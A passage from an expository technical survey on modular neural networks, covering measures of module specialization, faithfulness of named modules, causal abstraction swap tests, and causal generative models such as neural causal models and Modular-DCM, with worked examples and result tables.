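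The first reply supports using named modules, since ten names are easier to check than a million weights. The objection is also stronger against some names than others. The longitude module's single input supports its name, and radiologists' grades support "bone spurs", but the only support for P-NET's "cell cycle checkpoints" is how the module is wired.

### Separate parts can do the same job

A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense inside each part and sparse between parts, and functionally modular if each part performs a different sub-task. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network in which they could set the structural modularity and measure the functional modularity.

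The network has two sub-networks of 100 neurons, and each receives an image of a different handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. An efficient division of labour is for each sub-network to recognize its own digit and send the other only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Each sub-network has all 10,000 possible internal connections. Between the two, a fraction $p$ of the 10,000 possible connections exists in each direction, so the network has $20{,}000(1+p)$ connections and a share $1/(1+p)$ of them are internal. If one rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of connections, about half would be internal. The measure $Q$ is the difference between the two shares:

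$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac12 = \frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

It is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when the sub-networks are completely separate.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- **Retraining.** They passed each sub-network's output through five neurons, froze everything before them, and retrained the last weights to name one of the digits. The narrow passage was necessary because a readout from all 100 neurons could name the digit even when the weights between those neurons were random.
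- **Weight masks.** They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that could best recognize one digit without any change to their values, and counted how many of these lay in each sub-network.
- **Correlation.** They kept one digit the same, changed the other, and checked how similar a sub-network's activity remained.

Each measure gives a sub-network one value for its own digit and one for the other digit. The specialization score is

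$$\frac{\text{own} - \text{other}}{\text{own} + \text{other}}$$

For example, a sub-network that identifies its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time scores $0.6/1.2 = 0.5$. A sub-network that does equally well on both digits scores 0.

| Connections in each direction | $Q$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | No structural modularity |
| About 1,760 | 0.35 | Little or no specialization |
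| About 1,100 | 0.40 | The weight-mask score starts to rise substantially |
| 100 | 0.49 | The other two scores start to rise |
| 1 | 0.4999 | Strongest specialization |

At a $Q$ of 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5, there are still 100 connections each way to carry a one-bit message. Béna and Goodman suggest that the small size of the message may explain why specialization required such sparse connections. A task that needs more communication might have a different threshold. The result still shows that two parts of a network don't necessarily do different jobs just because few connections join them.

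### Conditions that favour specialization

Béna and Goodman (2025) published a revised and much longer version under a new title, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They reduced each module to 25 neurons and replaced the weight masks with an ablation test. They trained a readout to identify the digits from both modules, then measured how much its performance dropped when they removed one module. The main result held, with only weak specialization at values of $Q$ above 0.4.

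They also found that smaller modules specialized more, because a module with plenty of neurons can recognize both digits. Having fewer connections between modules encouraged specialization too. Strong correlation between the digits prevented it, since knowing one digit then makes the other much easier to predict. Giving both images to both modules reduced specialization substantially.

Specialization also depended on how the modules produced an answer. When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident one, one module often came to determine the answer and learned to recognize both digits, while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman note that this could also count as a kind of specialization, although their measures don't detect it.

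Specialization also changed while a network was processing a single input. In one experiment, the digits appeared at different times. While only one was visible, both modules began to specialize in it. Once both had appeared, each module specialized in its own digit, and specialization then declined as the modules exchanged information. A module's name can therefore be accurate at one step but not at a later one.

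Training can also produce the separation. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small networks to move around a grid, penalizing connections between distant neurons and letting neurons swap places during training to shorten the important connections. Separate modules emerged for horizontal and vertical movement, and the researchers report confirming these functions by altering the modules' weights before a run.

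The modules became fully independent only under strong penalties, which fits the finding that specialization needs near-complete separation. Success dropped moderately as a result, and the networks responded less to obstacles and more to the goal. In a task with two keys, both modules still used the identity of the target key because both needed it.

### Collapse and specialization

When a network has many modules, a router may use some of them for everything and others for nothing. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured this with artificial data in which the right division of labour was known. Each example has some numbers and a marker that says which rule to apply to them. In the simplest version, rule $c$ gives

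$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

They compared four kinds of model, with as many modules as rules in the last three:

- A monolithic model is one network that receives the numbers and the marker.
- In a modular model, each module produces an answer and a confidence, and the output is an average weighted by confidence.
- A "modular-op" model is the same except that the weights can depend only on the marker, not on the numbers.
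- In a "GT-modular" model (GT stands for ground truth), the researchers assign each rule to its own module, so specialization is perfect by design.

Collapse measures how unevenly a model uses its modules. If $R$ rules are equally common and $p(m)$ is the share of the work that goes to module $m$, the worst-case score is

$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

This score is 0 if every module does an equal share and 1 if at least one does nothing. A second score measures the average under-use across all modules.

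Even use doesn't imply specialization, so Mittal and colleagues had three further measures. One compares the pattern of use with the closest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. Another checks whether a module's share of the work changes when its rule becomes rarer or more common. The third uses the mutual information $I(m;r)$ between modules and rules:

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

Here 0 is perfect specialization and 1 is none. With four rules and four modules, the two formulas give:

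| Pattern of use | $C_W$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| One rule per module | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| Two modules take one rule each, a third takes two, the last is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module takes everything | 1 | 1 |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models with between 2 and 32 rules. The perfectly specialized models won most comparisons and learned faster, but their advantage was large only when there were many rules. With few rules, the monolithic models were often as good or better. The ordinary modular models beat the monolithic ones only by a small margin. Both kinds of model that had to learn the assignment suffered from collapse and poor specialization, which worsened as the number of rules increased. Letting only the marker decide the weights helped slightly.

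So the better solution was available, but training on the task alone did not find it. The researchers gave the models unlimited data but did not tune the training settings for each one, so better training might narrow the gap. The results favour assigning sub-tasks to named modules in advance, provided someone knows which sub-task each input requires. The measures show only when the network uses a module, not what the module computes.

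### Checking each step of an answer

Neural module networks assemble a tree of named modules for each question, so a person can write down what each module should output. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) did this for two datasets in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They call a network module-wise faithful if its modules' outputs match what a person would expect from their names.

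In the first dataset, NLVR2, the network must decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

$$\text{equal}\big(\text{count}(\text{find[dogs]}),\ \text{count}(\text{filter[black]}(\text{find[dogs]}))\big)$$

The "find" module gives each candidate box a probability of containing a dog. "Filter" keeps the black dogs, and the program compares their number with the total number of dogs. In one example, a basic network correctly answered that the sentence was false, but its "find" module had missed one of the dogs. The module had merged finding and filtering into a single step, so a reader who trusted its name would have misunderstood how the network reached its answer.

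The team marked the correct boxes for 536 examples and gave the networks the correct programs, so any fault had to be in the modules. They scored the boxes with F1, which combines precision and recall and which Zhou and colleagues also used for LeWi's arrows. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the object detector that proposes the boxes sometimes misses an object.

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
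|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count by adding probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with each word read out of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, with "find" and "filter" trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible count module had access to the image features, so it could do the work of "find" and "filter" itself. In one case it correctly counted three objects although most of the probabilities from "find" were meaningless. Adding up the probabilities prevents this because the count then depends only on them, but 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each then count as one object. The third design uses fewer than 300 parameters to discount overlapping and improbable boxes.

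Giving a module each word without its context removes a less obvious shortcut. Language models represent a word partly by the words around it, so "llamas" in a sentence about llamas eating also carries information about eating. A "find" module given this input missed the llamas in a photograph, presumably because none of them were eating. It found them once the researchers removed the other words from its input. The early training of "find" and "filter" used marked objects from a separate dataset, with questions such as "Are there any red cars?"

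These changes quadrupled the score but lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and the best network still reached only about half the possible score. Scores also varied widely by object, averaging 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, so a module's name may describe it well for common inputs but be wrong for rare ones.

The second dataset, DROP, has questions about passages of text. The team marked the phrases that each module should select in 215 questions, and scored the modules by

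$$-\sum_i \log(\text{probability given to phrase } i)$$

A lower score is better, although even a perfect module scores above zero when it has to divide its probability among several phrases. Training some modules on their expected outputs as well as on the final answers lowered the score from 11.2 to 6.5 without making the answers worse. Leaving out a module can also make the others less faithful. For instance, without a module that picks the largest number, "find touchdowns" has to find the longest touchdown itself.

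The "extract-answer" module could bypass the named steps and select an answer directly. Removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. A side channel in a concept bottleneck model creates the same trade-off.

Faithful modules did not always generalize better. In three tests on photographs, which used longer programs or new combinations of modules, the least faithful network tended to do best. On text, the researchers trained the modules on questions about maximum and "greater than" and tested them on minimum and "less than". Training on expected outputs raised the test score from 32.3 to 78.3. Subramanian and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that supervision makes module names more accurate, but mixed evidence that this accuracy makes a network more capable.

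### What experts in language models specialize in

The designers of an ordinary mixture of experts do not name the experts, so anyone who wants names must find them afterwards, much as Wentworth proposed. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested two language models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, to see whether each expert has one broad subject, such as medicine, or several narrow, unrelated ones.

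They started with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each expert, select the 20 features that best predict when the router will choose it.
2. Generate a short description of each feature from the text that activates it most.
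3. Sort all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning, and count how many clusters each expert's features fall into.

Lasy and colleagues found that, in the deepest layer they tested in each model, an expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6. They conclude that experts specialize in collections of mostly unrelated features, with some common theme.

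Their benchmark of one cluster for a single subject seems too strict. With 50 clusters, an expert in medicine might well have features in separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and procedures. But an average of 11 clusters is still hard to reconcile with a one-word name.

They suggest two reasons for the mixture. First, an expert can handle two unrelated subjects with little confusion because they rarely occur together. Second, the router has to balance the load among experts, and because a small batch of training text covers only a few subjects, it has to split each one among many experts.

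Longer descriptions can capture part of this pattern. When a language model used descriptions based on several features to predict whether an expert would be active, it scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 using descriptions based on which tokens the expert usually handles. Even the higher score is well below 1, so these descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained.

### Making modules compete

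In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tried to create more meaningful modules without naming them in advance. They divided a layer of an image classifier into blocks of neurons and kept only the most active block for each image. A penalty during training encouraged a clear choice of block for each image and equal use of the blocks over many images. Neither the penalty nor the choice of block used the image labels.

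With four blocks, the network classified 57.8% of images correctly, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between an image's class and its strongest block rose from 0.04 to 0.65, out of a possible 1.39. Images from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same block about three times as often as they would by chance. A rival method that penalizes connections between blocks reached a mutual information of only 0.05, which supports the earlier finding that sparse connections alone do little to make blocks specialize.

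To test whether each block was necessary for its classes, the researchers removed it and compared the loss of accuracy on those classes with the loss on all the others. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

| Layer | Method | Own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Competing blocks | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Second | Penalized connections | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
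| Second | Ordinary network | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Third | Competing blocks | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Third | Penalized connections | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Third | Ordinary network | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

Rossigneux and Haroun take the positive differences for competing blocks as evidence that the specialization is causal. But in the second layer, the difference is almost the same as in the ordinary network, although the mutual information is many times higher. The third layer provides better evidence. The methods are also hard to compare directly, because every block of the ordinary network contributes to every prediction, and a few blocks had most of the classes in the network with penalized connections.

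Competition during training affected whether a block could work alone. When the researchers kept all the blocks active in training and did not select a single block until test time, the blocks still favoured different classes, but each was unreliable without the others. A person could have given the blocks sensible names with or without competition.

### The swap test

Ablation shows that a module matters, but not that it represents what it is named for. Causal abstraction is a more demanding test. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate values, replaces one of those values inside the network, and checks whether the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. This adds a specific prediction to the substitution of internal values described earlier.

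Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example from addition. A simple algorithm adds the ones digits, notes whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens digits and the carry:

1. For $27 + 64$, the ones digits sum to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91.
2. For $18 + 11$, they sum to 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29.
3. Put the carry from the second sum into the first and leave everything else alone. The algorithm now gives 81.

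If part of a network represents the carry, swapping that part should change the network's answer from 91 to 81. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer.

In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance where the carry is, and it may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore search for an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the neurons' values into new coordinates, one of which is supposed to be the carry. Suppose the coordinates for two neurons are their sum and their difference. One input gives the neurons the values 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Another input gives 2 and 6, so the sum is 8. Replacing the first input's sum with 8 while keeping its difference of 2 gives the neurons the values 5 and 3, and the network continues from there.

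### When the map does the work

The test's result depends on how flexible the map may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main one is that different inputs produce different internal values. An unrestricted map can then act as a lookup table. It converts the internal values to the algorithm's variable, and after that variable is swapped, it converts the new value to some internal state that gives the predicted answer. Since the map does the computation in this case, a match is little evidence about how the network works.

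Their experiments confirm this. With flexible maps, language models with random weights passed 100% of the swap tests for an algorithm that identifies which person in a sentence receives something. Small trained models that could not do the task also passed.

Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, such as the sum and difference above, and the proof does not apply to these. But a linear map finds only what the network represents linearly, and growing evidence suggests that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a linear map, which may miss real structure, and a more flexible one, which can show structure that isn't there. They also found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, which suggests that the map's complexity is informative and worth reporting along with the score.

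*Parasite Features* shows that even linear maps can mislead. Consider an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Suppose a network has two internal values, $g$ and $n$. The first, $g$, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The second, $n$, determines the verb, which is "are" when $n$ is positive and "is" when $n$ is negative. Both subjects are singular, so $n = -1$ for both and the network correctly outputs "is" each time.

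Now choose the coordinates $u = g + n$ and $v = g$, and treat $u$ as the variable in the absurd rule. For "man", $u = -2$ and $v = -1$. For "woman", $u = 0$. Putting the woman's $u$ into the man's sentence gives

$$n = u - v = 0 - (-1) = 1$$

and the network says "are", just as the rule predicts. The opposite swap gives $n = -2 - 1 = -3$ and the verb "is", which the rule also predicts. The map has connected a value that the network never uses to one that controls the verb.

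The researchers found such a connection in a real language model, Pythia-1b, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found one for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, where the algorithm is entirely plausible. Swapping the supposed carry changed the answers as predicted. But deleting the two dimensions that contained it lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model did not need those dimensions, but not proof, because a network can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

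In an earlier dispute over a similar problem, according to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that some successful swaps are illusions because they use directions that have no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along such a direction, so using one doesn't by itself make an explanation wrong. The parasite argument avoids this reply because it relies on the two directions having no causal relation. It is easy to accept that gender and verb number are causally unrelated, but showing the same for a plausible algorithm takes further tests, such as the deletion above. Sutter and colleagues also grant that most parasite features are harmless, since nobody would propose the rules these features appear to follow.

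Named modules with fixed interfaces avoid much of the difficulty because their designers have already specified where each value should be, so there is no map to search for. In the crow and raven example, an engineer could swap the "black wings" values of 0.90 and 0.97. Both birds have black wings, so the label should stay the same, and a change would reveal leakage. The test requires an algorithm precise enough to predict the new output. The names "appearance" and "motion" are not enough for the video classifier, because the engineer would first have to decide the right label for a cyclist with a runner's rhythm.

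## Turning a known causal graph into a network of modules

Designers rarely have an algorithm precise enough for a swap test, but a known causal graph provides part of one. Each variable gets a module, the arrows determine the module's inputs, and recorded data show what it should output.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give its value from its direct causes and noise. The noise stands for every influence that the model leaves out. If $\text{pa}_i$ are the direct causes (or "parents") of variable $x_i$ and $u_i$ is its noise, then

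$$x_i = f_i(\text{pa}_i, u_i)$$

Wentworth's sprinkler example works well here without its last variable. The season $s$ affects both rain $r$ and the sprinkler $k$, and either can wet the pavement $w$. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(s,r,k,w) = P(s)\,P(r\mid s)\,P(k\mid s)\,P(w\mid r,k)$$

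Here $P(r\mid s)$ is the probability of rain in a given season. If each variable has two possible values, a full table of the 16 combinations requires 15 separate numbers, but the four factors require only $1+2+2+4=9$.

Any ordering of the variables gives a valid product. The causal order is special because we also assume the independence of mechanisms, meaning that each equation can change without changing the others. Rahman and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Modular Learning of Deep Causal Generative Models for High-dimensional Causal Inference*, build this into their definition of an intervention, which replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

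Suppose half the days fall in a dry season, when the sprinkler runs on 80% of days, and half in a wet season, when it runs on 20%. If the owner resets the timer so that the sprinkler runs on half the days in every season, only $P(k\mid s)$ changes. A module that guessed the season from the sprinkler would become less accurate, because a day with the sprinkler on had an 80% chance of being in the dry season before the reset and has a 50% chance after it, although the climate is the same.

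This makes a causal mechanism a natural module, because it can change separately in the world. The assumption would fail if, for example, the new timer came with a stronger pump, because the reset would then also change how often the sprinkler wets the pavement.

### From the graph to the network

For the sprinkler graph, the procedure has five steps:

1. Create one module for each of the four variables.
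2. Give each module the values of its direct causes and a random number as noise. If it rains on 10% of days in the dry season, the rain module could output "rain" in that season whenever its random number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.1.
3. Train each module on its own conditional distribution. The rain module needs only records of season and rain, and the pavement module needs records of rain, sprinkler and pavement.
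4. To simulate a day, run the modules in causal order, starting with the season.
5. To simulate an intervention, replace one module with a constant and run the others as before.

The fifth step separates seeing from doing. Suppose it rains on 60% of days in the wet season. Among days when the sprinkler happens to be on, 80% are in the dry season, so it rains on

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 20\%$$

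of them. If someone turns the sprinkler on every day, the seasons remain evenly split, and it rains on

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 35\%$$

of days. An ordinary network that predicts rain from the sprinkler would give 20% in both cases.

This arrangement is hierarchical by Quinn and colleagues' definition, since it has four of the six possible arrows. The training resembles the independent training of a concept bottleneck. The module names are better supported than P-NET's pathway names, because the "rain" module's output has to match records of rain.

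Researchers have built such networks from several kinds of component. *CasualSynth* (2026) lists CausalGAN, VACA and causal normalizing flows among the generators with a built-in causal graph, which lets researchers use them to answer questions about interventions without retraining.

### One network with masked weights

A designer can also build the graph into a single network by fixing some weights at zero, as P-NET's mask did. The network takes all the recorded values and makes a prediction for each variable. In the table below, rows are outputs and columns are inputs, both in the order season, rain, sprinkler, pavement. A 1 marks a permitted influence:

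$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mask has to block every route between an input and an output whose entry in $A$ is 0. A hidden neuron that takes the season as input can therefore feed the predictions for rain and the sprinkler, but not for the pavement. A neuron that takes rain and the sprinkler as input can feed only the pavement prediction.

*Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference* (2023) reports that a network with this kind of mask modelled artificial data and images of handwritten digits better than MADE, a masked network in which each variable can depend on all the earlier ones, as in a fully connected sequence. The comparison assumes the designer knows the true dependencies.

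The mask controls which inputs can affect a prediction, but it doesn't give each mechanism its own parameters. The predictions for rain and the sprinkler can share hidden neurons, because both depend on the season. If an engineer retrains the network after someone resets the sprinkler's timer, the rain predictions may change too. With separate modules, the engineer would retrain only the sprinkler module.

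### When two variables share an unobserved cause

Training each module separately works for the sprinkler because the noise terms are independent. They no longer are if something outside the records affects two variables at once. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, give an invented example about diet and blood pressure, with these shares of the population:

| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
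|---|---|---|
| Low-vegetable diet | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| High-vegetable diet | 35.2% | 21.1% |

An unrecorded factor makes some people both less likely to eat a high-vegetable diet and more likely to have high blood pressure. Among people on the diet, 37.5% have high blood pressure, so a blood pressure module trained by itself would predict 37.5% if everyone adopted it. The equations that generated the data give 46.9%. The module's prediction is too low because people who already eat the diet are less likely to have the unrecorded factor.

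In a causal graph, a two-headed arrow between diet and blood pressure represents a hidden cause of both. The corresponding network gives the diet and blood pressure modules the same random numbers, so their outputs can be related in ways that the one-way arrow from diet to blood pressure doesn't explain.

Sharing the random numbers makes the right answer possible, but the data still don't determine it. About 56.3% of people already eat the high-vegetable diet, and 21.1% of all people both eat it and have high blood pressure. The data don't show what would happen to the other 43.8% if they switched. If everyone ate the diet, the overall rate of high blood pressure could be anywhere from 21.1%, if none of those who switched had it, to 64.8%, if all of them did.

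Xia and colleagues built a network for each extreme, and both reproduce the table exactly. They also built one with no hidden cause, which gives 37.5%, and one in which blood pressure affects diet instead of the reverse. In the last network, changing diet has no effect, so the rate stays at the overall average of 51.6%.

Knowing the causal graph rules out only the reversed network. The other three respect the graph and fit the data perfectly, yet one implies that the diet is very good for blood pressure and another that it is harmful. Without the graph, we would also be unsure of the arrow's direction. *CasualSynth* notes that observational data can narrow down the true graph only to a class of equivalent ones.

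Xia and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their "neural causal models", which have one network per variable, can represent any structural causal model whose variables each take finitely many values, including its response to every intervention. But a perfect fit to observations almost never determines those responses without further assumptions, and a larger network or more data of the same kind would not help. If there are no hidden common causes, as in the sprinkler example, the correct graph and the observed distribution are enough to determine the effect of every intervention.

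### How a third variable can settle the answer

Xia and colleagues then add sodium intake to their example. Diet affects blood pressure only through sodium, and the hidden factor doesn't affect sodium directly. Causal researchers call this the front-door graph:

$$\text{diet} \to \text{sodium} \to \text{blood pressure}, \qquad \text{diet} \leftrightarrow \text{blood pressure}$$

The effect of diet can now be worked out in two parts, starting with its effect on sodium intake. Diet and sodium intake have no hidden common cause, so the observed rate of high sodium intake among people on the high-vegetable diet, 25%, is also the causal rate.

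The second part is the effect of sodium on blood pressure. Comparing people on the same diet removes the influence of the hidden factor on sodium, since it could reach sodium only through diet. With high sodium, 75% have high blood pressure on either diet. With low sodium, the rate is 53.6% on the low-vegetable diet and 25% on the high-vegetable diet. Weighting these by the shares of the population on each diet gives

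$$0.4375 \times 53.6\% + 0.5625 \times 25\% = 37.5\%$$

The two parts combine to

$$0.25 \times 75\% + 0.75 \times 37.5\% = 46.9\%$$

which is the true answer. Any network that respects this graph and reproduces the data will give the same figure, whatever functions its modules compute. The correct answer is therefore not evidence that a module works the way nature does, or that the shared random numbers correspond to the real hidden factor.

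### Training modules in groups

This calculation is easy with three yes-or-no variables. Rahman and Kocaoglu consider a version in which the middle variable is an image. Covid symptoms affect a chest X-ray, the X-ray affects a diagnosis of pneumonia, and the patient's unrecorded city affects both symptoms and diagnosis. There are too many possible X-rays to add up probabilities over all of them, but a network can generate examples. Their method, Modular-DCM, trains such a network in stages.

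In the diet example, the sodium module can train alone on records of diet and sodium, but the diet and blood pressure modules have to train together. If the diet module trained first, it could learn to output the right proportion of diets without using the random numbers it shares with the blood pressure module. Training the blood pressure module afterward could not restore the missing relationship between diet and blood pressure.

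Training these two together raises another problem. Feeding a sodium value into the blood pressure module simulates an intervention on sodium, while the records only show people who happened to have that sodium intake. Among people with high sodium, 30% eat the high-vegetable diet. If an experimenter gave everyone high sodium, the share would still be 56.3%, because sodium doesn't affect diet. In symbols,

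$$P(\text{diet, pressure} \mid do(\text{sodium})) \neq P(\text{diet, pressure} \mid \text{sodium})$$

where $do$ marks a value that someone sets from outside. The records for a given sodium intake are therefore the wrong target for training.

Modular-DCM avoids this by generating all three values for each simulated person. The diet module generates a diet, the sodium module uses it to generate a sodium level, and the blood pressure module uses that level to generate a blood pressure. Training then compares the three values with the records. This works only if the sodium module is already correct, so it must be trained first and then frozen.

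For larger graphs, the method works as follows:

1. Put variables in the same group if hidden causes link them, either directly or through a series of other variables.
2. For each group, find direct causes in other groups for which observing a value differs from setting it. The groups that contain those causes must train first. Merge any groups that would have to wait for each other.
3. Train the groups in that order and freeze each one when it is finished. Where necessary, include variables from earlier groups in the comparison with the records, as with sodium.

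Each variable still has its own module, but the group is now the smallest unit that can be trained separately. Rahman and Kocaoglu prove that the finished network correctly answers every question about interventions that can be answered from the graph and the observations. The proof assumes that the graph is correct, that each hidden cause affects exactly two variables, that every combination of values can occur, and that each network learns its target distribution. Image generators only approximate their target distributions, so the method also needs experimental support.

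### How well Modular-DCM works

Rahman and Kocaoglu first tested a front-door graph in which a digit, 0 or 1, determines a handwritten image, and the image determines an attribute. A hidden variable affects both the digit and the attribute. They compared Modular-DCM with a neural causal model (NCM), which trains all its modules at once, and with a version of Modular-DCM that doesn't train in stages.

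The first three columns of results give the total variation distance from the true probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The last column measures how far the generated images are from real ones, where lower is also better.

| Method | Digit and attribute, no intervention | Attribute, digit set to 0 | Attribute, digit set to 1 | Image score |
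|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCM | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 59.6 |
| Modular-DCM without stages | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 80.7 |
| Modular-DCM | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 27.2 |

NCM's error was 0.43 when the digit was set to 0, which was hard to predict from its errors without an intervention. Its image module produced fairly realistic digits, but often the wrong ones. When the researchers asked for equal numbers of 0s and 1s, a classifier labelled 19% of the images as 0 and 81% as 1.

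The image scores are not directly comparable, because Modular-DCM used a pre-trained image generator. The researchers therefore gave NCM a pre-trained generator too, and continued to train all the modules together. NCM's image score worsened from 26.6 to 192.3, which is good evidence for freezing a module that already works.

A second graph had two image variables, one of which could be trained separately. Modular-DCM's image scores were 32.9 and 11.8, while NCM's were 80.5 and 65.2. The benefit of training modules separately depends on how many hidden causes there are. In random graphs with 50 variables and about a third as many hidden causes, the largest group that had to train together contained about 20 modules on average, whereas NCM would have to train all 50 together.

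Modular-DCM also improved a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of celebrities. In the training photographs, men wore glasses more often than women, and the classifier was right for only 81% of women with glasses. Using an existing face generator as its image module, Modular-DCM produced 10,000 faces in which sex and glasses were unrelated. Adding these to the original photographs raised the accuracy for women with glasses to 90%.

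Training on the generated faces alone gave only 67% accuracy for people with glasses. The intervention had removed the misleading correlation, but Rahman and Kocaoglu suggest that the image module produced too little variety, especially in sunglasses, to represent the full range of real faces.

### Checking whether the data settle a question

Before trusting a network's answer about an intervention, a researcher needs to know whether another network could fit the same data and give a different answer. Xia and colleagues search for such a pair by training two copies of the network. Both have to fit the data, but one also tries to make the answer as high as possible and the other as low as possible. The first copy minimizes

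$$-\log P(\text{data}) - \lambda \log P(y \mid do(x))$$

The first term measures how badly the network fits the data, and the second rewards a high probability of $y$ after the intervention. The weight $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.001, so the fit matters most by the end of training. In the diet example, the two copies should approach 64.8% and 21.1% without sodium, and both should approach 46.9% when sodium is included.

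Xia and colleagues tried this on eight small graphs with yes-or-no variables and 10,000 records each. The gap between the copies slowly shrank towards zero on the four graphs where the data determine the effect, but grew quickly and stayed large on the other four. Imperfect training always leaves some gap, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. They chose theirs by looking at the gaps in earlier runs, and a cut-off that works for small graphs might not work for a network that generates images.

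They also trained a model that did not use the causal graph and treated the observed relationship as the causal effect. More data improved its fit on all four graphs where an answer exists, but its estimate of the effect was still wrong on three of them.

Even perfect experiments leave some questions open. Suppose half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Both possibilities fit the same causal graph and the results of every experiment that compares groups of patients, but they differ on whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway.

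### Recent tests on interventions

Most tests of causal networks use a few hand-picked artificial systems. In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) instead generated systems at random and calculated the true effects from their equations. They tested four methods on 500 systems per setting, with five questions about each system. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated effect and the share of attempts that failed because of numerical problems.

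| Method | Linear equations | Neural equations | Neural, more variables | Same, with 50 records instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCM | 0.462 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Causal normalizing flow | 0.463 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| VACA | 0.421 (53% failed) | 0.009 (5% failed) | 0.009 (12% failed) | 0.010 |
| Diffusion model | 0.153 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.078 |

The diffusion model was the best of the four on linear equations and the worst on neural ones. Even on linear equations, its largest error was 34, over 200 times its average. A designer who relied on one favourable test could easily pick the wrong method. Panayiotou and colleagues describe these results as a demonstration of their generator, not a definitive ranking.

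NCM did equally well with a twentieth of the data, which is also odd. It may need few records, or the effects in these systems may be so small that any estimate near zero scores well. A baseline that always predicts zero would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the four methods is one.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers trained on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which ink colour corresponded to the size of the number. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes 26% of the time, as often as labels based on colour alone would. The original pictures could not have revealed this because their colours and shapes always agreed.

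Their remedy starts with a list of candidate causal models that fit the observations. It picks an intervention on which the candidates disagree, performs it on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no permitted intervention below a set cost can distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the list, every remaining candidate then correctly predicts the results of all such interventions. For the digit classifiers, this took an average of 13.6 edits per picture.

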